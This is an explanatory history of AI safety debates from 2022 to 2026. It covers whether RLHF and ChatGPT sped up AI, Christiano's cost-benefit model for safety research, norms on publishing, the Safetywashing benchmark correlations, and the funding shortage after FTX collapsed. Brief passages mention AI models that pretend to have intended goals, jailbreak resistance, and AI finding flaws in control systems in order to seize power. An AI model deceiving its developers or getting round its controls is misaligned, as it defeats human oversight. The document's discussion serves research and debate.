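Conjecture, an alignment startup in London, generalised this reply in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that research markets are not efficient. Every obvious opportunity gets taken only when many informed people compete for it, and before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and commercial pressure was low. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps before it answers. A small circle of hobbyists around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, labs began training models to reason this way.

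Christiano is probably right that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and Conjecture is probably right that it would have taken them longer than he assumed. Other researchers were clearly going to find the idea. Besides the work from 2012 and earlier, Ouyang and colleagues cite other groups that had used human feedback to improve translation, dialogue and story writing by 2020. But the three labs that had turned the idea into a general assistant by 2022 all relied on people who had come to it through alignment research, and two of the teams included former colleagues of Christiano's. Hassabis, who ran a large and well-funded lab, did not expect this to work.

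Habryka noticed an inconsistency in how people defended the work. Before ChatGPT, they argued that it was valuable because it might not happen otherwise, but Christiano now argued that it did little harm because it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that doing it sooner let researchers start sooner on the next problem. That is coherent, but if his team brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward a year of commercial benefit along with a year of safety research.

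### How much time it cost

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, with at least half of that due to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting investment broadly enough to include spending inside companies such as Google. Habryka guessed that this broader total would be $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. An extra $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

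Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring powerful AI. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought the investment had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. He expected more of this money than usual to go straight towards general AI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had set off a much worse race between Google and Microsoft. Attributing half of Habryka's estimate to RLHF gives 4 to 8 weeks.

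In a footnote he added later, Christiano estimated that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, or a few days in total. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. However, he calls the percentage a "wild" guess, and Habryka says much the same about one of the multipliers behind his own figure.

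Conjecture objected to this way of counting. It argued that AI progress is roughly exponential at first, so a small push early on has large consequences later and could bring a catastrophe significantly closer. This is only partly right. Suppose that capabilities double every year and a new technique gives systems a one-off improvement of 2%. Every later milestone then arrives about ten days early, and that lead does not grow as the curve gets steeper.

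The delay grows only if the technique also raises the rate of progress, for example by attracting investors and talented people who stay. ChatGPT very likely did that. Christiano himself suspected that drawing more people into the field mattered more than the weeks. The lower estimates treat the effect as a single step, so they are probably too low, but nobody in the exchange could measure by how much.

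Conjecture also objects that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher reasons that theirs does not matter, and this objection is harder to answer. Ngo makes a related point about the ChatGPT team in 2022. They could tell themselves that another lab would release a chatbot if they didn't, but the labs most likely to do so were also staffed by people worried about AI risk, who could say the same about OpenAI. Anthropic did hold its assistant back, and that gained a few months at most.

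### The overhang argument

Christiano's third reason implies that speeding up AI progress can be beneficial. If companies discovered the value of chatbots in 2026 instead of 2022, chipmakers would have had four more years to build faster chips, and investors would have had no reason to spend much on AI in the meantime. The companies could then make several years' worth of progress in one. Christiano preferred more gradual progress. He would rather have the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending afterwards. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous level, so he wanted that period to last as long as possible.

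Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities. It argued that researchers can't tell in advance which discoveries are safe with which model, so finding them all as early as possible is reckless.

Three years later, Ngo criticised how people used the argument. Whatever they wanted to speed up, they could assume that some other bottleneck would limit progress later. Christiano applied this reasoning to investment, better use of existing models and public understanding of AI. Meanwhile, others in AI safety were working to loosen the remaining limits, such as visa restrictions on foreign researchers. Ngo recalls Sam Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

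The supply of chips was the most plausible remaining bottleneck, but *What just happened?* gives reasons to doubt that one too. ChatGPT used up spare computing power, but it also led companies to build much more. AI investment made up 39% of real growth in the US economy in the first nine months of 2025.

Defenders replied in the comments that Ngo had attacked the wrong version of the argument. One wrote that nobody denied that working on AI now makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, but that progress will be slower once systems reach the dangerous level because fewer chips will exist by then. This holds even if AI systems improve themselves through software alone, since they would have less hardware to do it on.

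The correction is fair, but it assumes that AI progress doesn't speed up growth in the chip supply. The same commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations attract investment in hardware, which can undo the benefit. Another commenter expected self-improving AI to arrive within two or three years, just as spending on chips grows fastest. If so, an early start was close to the worst possible timing. This reason has held up the least well of Christiano's three. Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, otherwise defended Christiano's reasoning at length, but thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

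### Ngo's proposed norms and the replies

Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He doubts that anyone can estimate such effects reliably, least of all people with a salary or a reputation at stake. His complaint is that the field accepted convenient estimates from colleagues it did not want to offend, and he includes himself. In place of further estimates, he proposes rules of conduct:

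- Treat a promise to speed up AI a little for the sake of safety like a promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts.
- Choose as if many other people will make the same choice, because some of them will.
- State in public which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when they turn out to be false.
- Be willing to give up money, prestige or power. He cites MIRI's rule against publishing, and a researcher known as Janus who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became common and did not publicise it widely.

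Ngo originally contrasted these examples with that of Dario Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. He retracted the claim after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months.

Marks found the post a serious challenge to his own career, because at each point he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the costs. He argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will help to sell those products, and this alone doesn't show that the work was a mistake. He also thought that current systems could have been much worse, since they could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and many of them reason in ordinary language that people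 can read. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck.

Neither could prove his case, and a third reply suggested measuring how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities. *Safetywashing* reported that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, including those that measure how well a model matches human preferences. It recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark publish this correlation. Doing so would make it harder to present ordinary capabilities progress as safety progress, though it would not show what a piece of research caused.

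Another exchange concerned what people could have known at the time. A commenter recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and a critic of the labs, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to summarise text, because its researchers had predicted that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard and had then measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising evidence and said it moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

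The most practical objection came from Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. It published none of them and went back to theory. He wrote that nobody gives credit for holding back, and that the group had trouble keeping its people and raising money. Had it published the ideas instead, it might have grown and made its members better known. Its funding improved only in 2026. Ngo answered that a community that rewarded such restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if it stayed smaller.

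## 2022 to 2024: whether to publish a fix for a flawed safety technique

Jan Kulveit's group in Prague kept quiet about ideas that would mainly have made language models more capable. Deciding whether to publish is harder when an idea would make a safety technique work better. Suppose a researcher outside the labs reduces sycophancy in models trained with RLHF by changing how the reward model learns, so that it stops favouring answers that agree with the user. Any lab that trains with human feedback could adopt the change soon after reading about it.

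People in AI safety argued about decisions like this from 2022 to 2024, mostly on LessWrong and related forums. They often disagreed because they worried about different harms.

### What could go wrong, and what secrecy costs

One worry is that the fix makes models more capable. A reward model that scores correct answers above agreeable ones will probably produce a more accurate assistant, and other developers may find that the same method helps with programming or mathematics.

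Another concern is that the fix makes a risky product fit to sell. Hospitals have little use for an assistant that agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis. A fix that stops this brings in customers and money, even if the underlying model is no more capable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes this among its objections to safety work inside the labs, because techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products.

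Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, disagreed about how to count this commercial effect. Christiano pointed out that unreliability keeps many companies from using AI, so almost any practical work on robustness or honesty makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks wanted to count only improvements in general abilities such as reasoning and planning. He accepted that safety work makes AI easier to sell, but thought this sped up AI far less than direct capabilities work did. He added that anyone who avoided everything that might attract investment would have to stop warning people about AI, because warnings also attract attention.

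The third worry is that a lab might mistake a partial solution for a complete one and launch a system that it would otherwise have held back. For example, a method might give a model the right goals in training but fail to detect a model that only pretends to have them. One forum commenter thought this risk could justify hiding a partial solution even if it did nothing to advance capabilities. Another replied that a researcher can describe the gaps when publishing the method, and that the leading labs would press ahead with or without a solution. The first commenter mostly accepted the point about the labs, but said that describing a gap does little good if readers don't believe the problem exists.

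The harm from false confidence depends on how AI systems fail. If each improvement makes accidents a little rarer or milder, a partial fix is useful. If systems seem safe up to some level of ability and then fail disastrously, a partial fix may remove only the small early accidents that would have made a company stop. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies. If its maker fixed that, the robot would sell well, and the maker might then build a much more powerful one with a flaw nobody had noticed. False confidence is a weak reason to withhold the sycophancy fix, because few people would mistake a less flattering chatbot for a solution to alignment.

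Keeping the fix secret also has drawbacks. As with MIRI's secret programme, other researchers can't check it, and it may not work as well as its inventor thinks. A newcomer needs publications to get a job or a grant, and published work attracts academics who might otherwise never hear of the problem.

There is also a chance that nobody else will find the fix soon, in which case the labs will go on training sycophantic models. As with RLHF, the longer others would take to find it, the more publishing adds to the possible harm as well as the benefit, although people often treat the delay only as a reason to publish.

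### A newcomer's dilemma

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* describes its author's attempt to decide whether to publish an idea for aligning AI. The author was torn between thinking that a beginner's work would have no effect and worrying that the idea might do serious harm if somebody used it. The author particularly feared that a partly aligned AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, which could be worse than extinction. Seeing no reliable way to estimate that risk, the author decided to show the idea to someone more experienced before publishing.

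Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher on the inner workings of AI models, objected in the comments. He said he had seen many newcomers become anxious and unproductive for fear of doing accidental harm, although a first project hardly ever matters that much. He also saw a drawback in asking a senior researcher for permission, and said he would have published fewer blog posts himself if he had felt obliged to ask. The author answered that publishing is irreversible. Nanda replied that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible, so the author also had to show that the consequences were likely to be large.

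The author later added a note agreeing with Nanda. In it, the author reports having been too new to judge the danger, and says that trying never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had slowed their progress. This is only one case, but first-hand accounts of caution slowing someone's progress are rare.

### Christiano's model

Christiano thought the argument needed numbers. In a comment that *The Security Mindset* quotes, he proposed a model with three quantities:

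- **A** is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He suggested 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- **B** is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He suggested 10%.
- **C** is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He suggested 10, which he considered conservative.

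He wrote that the harm divided by the benefit is roughly A × B × C, which follows from the definitions. If 100 of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety, A is 10%. In a year, each safety researcher moves the safety field forward by a hundredth of a year, or about 88 hours. A person working directly on capabilities moves the whole of AI forward by roughly a thousandth of a year, or about 9 hours. The safety researcher's side effect on capabilities is a tenth of that (B), or 53 minutes. Because C is 10, those 53 minutes do as much harm as losing about 9 hours of safety progress. The harm is therefore 10% of the benefit, which matches 0.1 × 0.1 × 10. If only 10 of the 1,000 worked on safety, it would be 1%.

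Christiano's own estimate was about 1%. He thought capabilities research accounted for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, and that the rest came from things like more computing power and experience with products. He also expected that if safety researchers avoided 30% of their possible topics as too risky, they would lose at least two to four times as much as if they cut back evenly on all topics, partly because people would crowd into the topics that remained.

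The result changes a great deal with B and C:

| B | C | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 1% | Harm as a share of benefit if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 10 | 100% | 1,000% |
| 10% | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 1,000% |

The work does more harm than good if A × B × C is above 100%. That requires B × C to be more than 10 if A is 10%, and more than 100 if A is 1%. Christiano had the impression that many people in AI safety put B at around 100%, and as high as 1,000% for the alignment work they considered good. He said side effects would be worth thinking about at 100% and a major consideration at 1,000%.

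A value above 100% would mean that safety researchers speed up AI more by accident than they could on purpose. This might happen if, as one commenter thought, people worried about AI safety have unusually good ideas about how to design AI. The commenter's example was Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano answered that the AI field has plenty of clever ideas and consistently overrates them compared with spending money on bigger models. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by deliberately building large models such as GPT-3, and much less through the side effects of safety research.

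A has probably risen, judging by safety's growing share of conference papers, though this is only a rough guide to its share of researchers. In a larger field, each researcher contributes a smaller part of total safety progress, so the same side effect is larger relative to that contribution. Even with A at 8.3%, safety's share of papers in 2026, the harm is only about 8% of the benefit if Christiano's other values are unchanged.

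### From the average to a single paper

Christiano's 10% for B is an average over all safety work, but the researcher with the sycophancy fix needs the value for one paper. That value is the work the paper saves capabilities researchers divided by the work it saves safety researchers. If A is 10% and C is 10, the paper does more harm than good when it saves capabilities researchers more work than it saves safety researchers. If A is 1%, it does so only when it saves capabilities researchers more than ten times as much work.

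An improvement to RLHF could easily pass the lower of these thresholds, because far more people train commercial models than study how the training goes wrong. Someone can therefore accept Christiano's model, agree that side effects are a minor problem for the field as a whole, and still have good reason to withhold a particular result.

*The Security Mindset* also adapts the model to single papers, but says that honest numbers are almost impossible to find and that people's intuitions about their own important ideas are rarely reliable. It suggests that work may not be safe to share openly if the case for publishing depends on one of these unknowable quantities turning out well. This test is very strict, since nearly every case depends on at least one of them.

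Researchers also struggle to learn from experience which results are safe to publish. Most papers barely affect safety or capabilities, but a few have an enormous effect. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was probably one of these. A researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned very little about whether it is safe to publish a major one.

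Christiano suspected that many arguments about a project's side effects were really disagreements about whether it would make AI safer. A project with almost no safety benefit is a waste of time even if it has no side effects. Someone who thinks that reducing sycophancy does nothing about the serious risks should therefore object to the research itself, before worrying about whether to publish it.

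### Soares on differential progress as an excuse

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI criticised an argument he kept hearing, that a project advances capabilities but is good overall because it advances alignment more. He thought most such projects did more harm than good, because some alignment work has to be done in sequence, with each idea building on the last. Many people can study the behaviour of today's models at the same time, but a new theory of how minds work may need one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts, and then students who learn the theory from the start and find its faults.

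Soares illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and alignment needs 25 years of work that adding people can't speed up, plus 900 years of work that many people can share. A project that immediately finished all the shared work but brought AGI two years closer would leave 24 years for the work that needs 25.

Christiano's model can't represent this, because it treats every month of lost time as equally harmful. In Soares's example, the first year lost is harmless and the second is fatal. The example shows that a project can have a very good ratio of safety to capabilities and still be a disaster. It doesn't show that alignment needs decades of sequential work, and Christiano complained that Soares gave no real evidence for that claim. If most of the useful work can be divided among many people, Christiano's model is a better guide.

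A reader added that because the benefits of most alignment research lie in the future, a researcher can argue that almost any project is good overall, and people tend to find such arguments for projects they already wanted to do. Soares's own exceptions are open to the same suspicion. He felt much more positive about theoretical research like MIRI's, even though it might also advance capabilities, provided the researchers did not publish large advances that were likely to bring AGI closer.

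### Judging papers case by case

In 2023 two alignment researchers asked colleagues whether it was safe to publish interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models and seems at first to have few commercial uses. They found one clear example of such work contributing to capabilities research. Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. Two papers on improving AI capabilities then cited this work as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed the connection. According to another researcher, both papers came from the same lab.

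The two researchers knew of very few other capability gains from interpretability, but did not find this very reassuring, because the field understood too little about AI models for its findings to be much use for anything yet. Tools good enough to show whether a model is deceiving people might also show engineers why it performs badly.

They recommended judging each paper by how much it helps alignment compared with capabilities. New insights into how neural networks work in general carry the most risk, because they can lead to better designs. Methods for detecting whether a model has learned a particular concept carry less, and another example of something already known carries very little. They advised researchers who were unsure to show the work to a few trusted people before publishing.

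Nanda thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without helping anyone understand models, but not worth tracing every indirect effect. He and Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, said that if a result is too dangerous to publish, it is often better to work on something else. That advice doesn't help someone who has already found a fix. A developer could use the sycophancy fix more directly than most interpretability papers, which makes it riskier by that measure. However, the fix only makes anyone safer if the labs adopt it, so withholding it from them would lose the benefit.

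### Stopping publication altogether

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI. Leake argued that hardly any research helps only alignment, and that people working on capabilities are more numerous and have far more money to make use of whatever is published. Leake therefore wanted researchers to share results only in private, with people they trust. Leake admitted that no good system for this existed, and advised people in the meantime to keep their ideas to themselves or do something else, such as play the computer game Factorio. Leake accepted that this would slow alignment research, but expected it to slow capabilities research more.

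Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that Leake greatly overestimated how easily an idea advances capabilities. He argued that AI researchers see more ideas than they could test, that most are busy trying to persuade others of their own, and that they lack evidence about which ideas work. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with him, said that a researcher would have to go well out of their way to test an idea for improving capabilities, and would surely notice having done so. A third objection was that people can't think well about a hard problem in an atmosphere of paranoid secrecy.

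John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, had earlier made a similar argument that he called the "nobody cares" model. In this model, most papers get almost no readers and turning a theory into a working system takes months of effort, so capabilities researchers will ignore a theorist's work and the theorist can publish freely. He said this holds only if the theorist does not publish an impressive demonstration, is not well known outside alignment, and has not found something that immediately improves AI.

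Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, worried more about a few pioneers who know what they are looking for than about the thousands of people who follow fashionable results. He compared the pioneers to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else is improving trains. The rocket builder needs heat-resistant tiles and will search obscure papers for them. Wentworth was largely persuaded. Another theorist called the "nobody cares" model self-defeating, since research that nobody reads can't help alignment either.

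Under the model, the researcher with the sycophancy fix has little protection. The labs already use RLHF and want it to work better, and a chart showing that the fix works would be the kind of demonstration Wentworth warned about. Gao's reply is also weaker here, because the researcher would be publishing a tested improvement with the evidence.

Another complaint was that fear of speeding up AI had become a reason for doing nothing. One critic argued that people feel responsible for harm they might cause by acting but not by holding back, and that they doubt uncertain benefits but readily believe in uncertain harms. The critic wanted them to stop thinking about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk from AI. Byrnes answered that losing time to prepare is part of the risk, so ignoring timelines makes no sense. He decided case by case what to publish, found this "super annoying and stressful",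 and never knew whether he had decided correctly.

### Sharing with fewer people

Several proposals were meant to keep the benefits of discussion without publishing to everyone. Conjecture thought a merely plausible argument did not justify advancing capabilities, and in 2022 it adopted an internal policy for information that could do harm if it spread. The policy classed each project as secret, private or public, according to who was allowed to know about it. *The Security Mindset* proposed a similar policy for alignment ideas likely to speed up capabilities, make AI easier to sell, or make a bad outcome worse.

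Soares wanted a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought interpretability was not yet close to dangerous discoveries, and that secrecy would stop the field from growing. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains first. He wanted researchers to start working in private before then. Others suggested confidentiality agreements, a shared list of trusted people, or a private version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers.

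Networks like these have some problems in common:

- If ten people have the same idea, the one who thinks it least dangerous can publish it for all of them. The decision then falls to whoever has the most optimistic view of the risk, even if the other nine are right.
- People who worry about AI can still be careless. Wentworth warned against assuming that an idea is safe with everyone in one's own circle.
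- Sudden silence can give the secret away. During the Second World War the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and used this in a letter urging Stalin to start an atomic bomb project.
- A tool improves when thousands of people use it, report faults and make small changes. One commenter would gladly accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good, widely used software for looking inside models.

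Another option was a single organisation whose staff share everything with each other and nothing with outsiders. One critic of MIRI thought MIRI could have been such an organisation by running several teams with competing approaches, but had instead left outsiders unable to learn from its failures. The critic also acknowledged that an organisation big enough to house many approaches may become slow and badly run. Such an organisation would help with recruitment only for the people it hired.

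Byrnes has a simpler method. If an idea is important and anyone building AGI would have to discover it eventually, he keeps it to himself until somebody else publishes it, and then discusses it freely. This works well for theories that are only useful once AGI is near, but badly for sycophancy, because people are already using the flawed models.

Any of these methods that gets the sycophancy fix to the labs also gives them its commercial benefit. The researcher could tell every lab privately, which would at least keep the idea from less careful developers, but for the companies that matter most, this would have nearly the same effect as publishing.

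### Measuring the overlap

Most of these arguments depend on how strongly safety and capabilities are correlated, which people had largely judged by intuition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting ordinary capabilities progress as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical questions. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

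They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their result on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to be less safe. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two capabilities tests was 67.5%.

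| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long passages, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Knowing how likely its own answers are to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
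| Resisting prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests were closely tied to general ability. A lab could improve its results on these tests just by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as safety progress. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to leave the problems these tests measure alone, because larger models will probably solve them anyway, and to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models get larger.

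The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Of two common ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the measure in the table had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so a more knowledgeable model can score better without judging its own confidence any better.

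On this evidence, sycophancy is a good problem for a safety researcher to work on. More capable models were more sycophantic, so labs were not going to solve the problem just by making models bigger. This also makes it harder to dismiss a fix as capabilities research. But the correlations describe how existing models differ, and a new training method could still both reduce sycophancy and improve reasoning. To find out, the researcher would have to train the same model with and without the fix and test both versions for general ability.

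The study also leaves out commercial value, which was Christiano's concern in his exchange with Hendrycks, one of its co-authors. Resistance to jailbreaks correlates negatively with capabilities, yet a bank may refuse to use a chatbot that lacks it. A low correlation is therefore some reassurance that a safety fix won't make AI more capable, but the fix could still make AI easier to sell.

Research from 2026 mostly supports the view that a model's capability doesn't determine how it behaves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from the same developer and found that capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with a measure of misaligned behaviour and +0.26 with resistance to jailbreaks, both close to zero. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in misalignment rankings and more than half of the variation in jailbreak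 rankings. The jailbreak test can't separate the best models, though, because 11 of the 22 refused every harmful request.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well 15 models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, found a similar pattern within model families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reported that training specifically for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than general capability progress would predict.

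Greater ability can make a model less safe by some standards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not.

These results make it more plausible that B is small for work on model behaviour, such as reducing sycophancy. They also weaken the case for waiting, because labs that only make their models more capable may never fix such problems.

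### Publication practice in 2026

Safety researchers now publish a great deal, and few of the precautions proposed between 2022 and 2024 have become standard. Individual researchers and their employers still largely decide what to publish. Some organisations have their own rules, including Resolution, a large non-profit outside the labs.

The argument has moved on to research that AI systems do themselves. Some safety researchers want to make models better at philosophy and other reasoning whose answers are hard to check, so that the models can help with alignment. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, objects that the same skills would help AI systems do capabilities research. It cites chain-of-thought prompting as a warning, because that also looked harmless at first. The post also doubts that better reasoning would help much while people still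 can't trust the models' motives.

In reply, one writer accepted that there would be some side effects but expected them to be small, because AI companies already work so hard on automating their own research that a few outsiders would add little. The writer compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. Teaching a model to debate in Ainu would make it much better at debating in Ainu but hardly any better at debating in general. The writer worried more about skills that companies do not deliberately train and that an AI could use to seize power, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it.

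They still disagree about the size of B, and neither offers a measurement. The post's author would be persuaded by examples of researchers improving one narrow skill with a method that did not work for other skills. Until then, the author wants anyone doing such research to ask critics how it could do harm, in public where that is safe, and to write down in advance what they will do with a dangerous result.

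## 2022 to 2024: the loss of funding and the call for more organisations

Until late 2022, AI safety funders usually had more money than good projects to spend it on. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post from that period, explains why. Universities offered little suitable training, the few research organisations each took on only a few people at a time, and grantmakers lacked the staff to evaluate unknown applicants. They relied instead on reputation, which was hard for newcomers to earn without a job in the field. New organisations would therefore be started mostly by experienced people leaving existing ones, so the field would grow slowly.

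Commenters disagreed about whether more money would produce better research. One argued that nobody understood the alignment problem well enough to divide it among new staff, so large sums would go to whoever looked best to funders. Another thought scarce money made this problem worse, because rejected applicants learn to propose whatever funders seem to like.

### What the collapse of FTX removed

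In February 2022 the Future Fund opened, with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had promised to give away his entire fortune, which one estimate put at more than $22 billion (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). The fund paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion.

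The Future Fund's staff wanted to learn how to give away money on a large scale (Future Fund, 2022). They invited applications from anyone and also tried regranting, in which chosen people receive a budget to pass on to others. By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (American Bankruptcy Institute [ABI], 2023), and by September its awards had reached $160 million.

AI safety received about $32 million of this between February and August, according to one estimate based on the fund's public list of grants. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent a little over $70 million on AI safety in the whole of 2022.

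FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned, writing that they were "devastated" because they expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Months later, some recipients still hadn't been paid, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Others had received their money but feared having to repay it, or felt uneasy about keeping it. Payments made in the last three months before the bankruptcy were most at risk of being reclaimed, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had. FTX later sued the organisation that runs LessWrong.

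AI safety and related causes also lost the several hundred million dollars a year that people had expected from the Future Fund. The fund's generosity had encouraged people to start projects and change careers, and they now needed other funders. Those funders had less to give because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants.

### The shortage of 2023

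In July 2023 the theorist John Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) that grantmakers who used to struggle to find good projects now had to turn them down for lack of money. He concluded that it made much less sense for them to pay to recruit and train beginners. His report was based mostly on conversations with grantmakers, and he didn't know how long the shortage would last.

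Figures from two funds support his report. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly gives small grants to individuals and small groups. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million, and it accepted 37% of applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*. Later that year it appealed to the public for money. Linch (2023), one of its managers, set out the budget for the next six months:

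- The fund wanted to give $1 million a month, which came to $6.2 million with running costs.
- It expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 they gave, making $2.1 million.
- That left a gap of $4.1 million.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who helped assess applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of those he looked at, far more than the fund could afford. But by mid-September donors had given $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for that period. In December EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, announced that donors had used up all $3.5 million of the matching money offered by Open Philanthropy.

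The other fund was Lightspeed Grants, a new body financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It received about 600 applications asking for around $150 million. That total is a poor measure of the shortage because it includes bad proposals. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard of earlier rounds, and expected to find another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which announced the grants. That was between a third and a half of the amount the evaluator had found or expected to find.

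Money was not the only limit. A commenter under Wentworth's post compared AI safety grants from two funders in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

A small grant can take as much work to assess as a large one, so a funder with few staff can spend more by making large grants to organisations it knows. The commenter thought a well-known organisation might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The individual also had few independent alternatives, because Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year.

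### A new organisation in London

Marius Hobbhahn, who had been doing a doctorate in machine learning, launched Apollo Research in London with several colleagues in May 2023, in the middle of this shortage. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues (2023) said they would look for deception, meaning cases where a model seems to have the goals its developers intended but does not. One team would test how models behave and another would study their inner workings.

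Apollo Research paid less than its competitors and operated under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, an established research non-profit. The founders considered selling audits or software, but they were wary of the incentives that paying customers would create and preferred philanthropic or public money. They said they could use another $7 million to $10 million.

In June, Apollo Research received $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). It also asked for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers through Manifund, a site where donors choose projects (*Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*). Each researcher would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing power. At that price, the Open Philanthropy grant would pay for six to ten people for a year.

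### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

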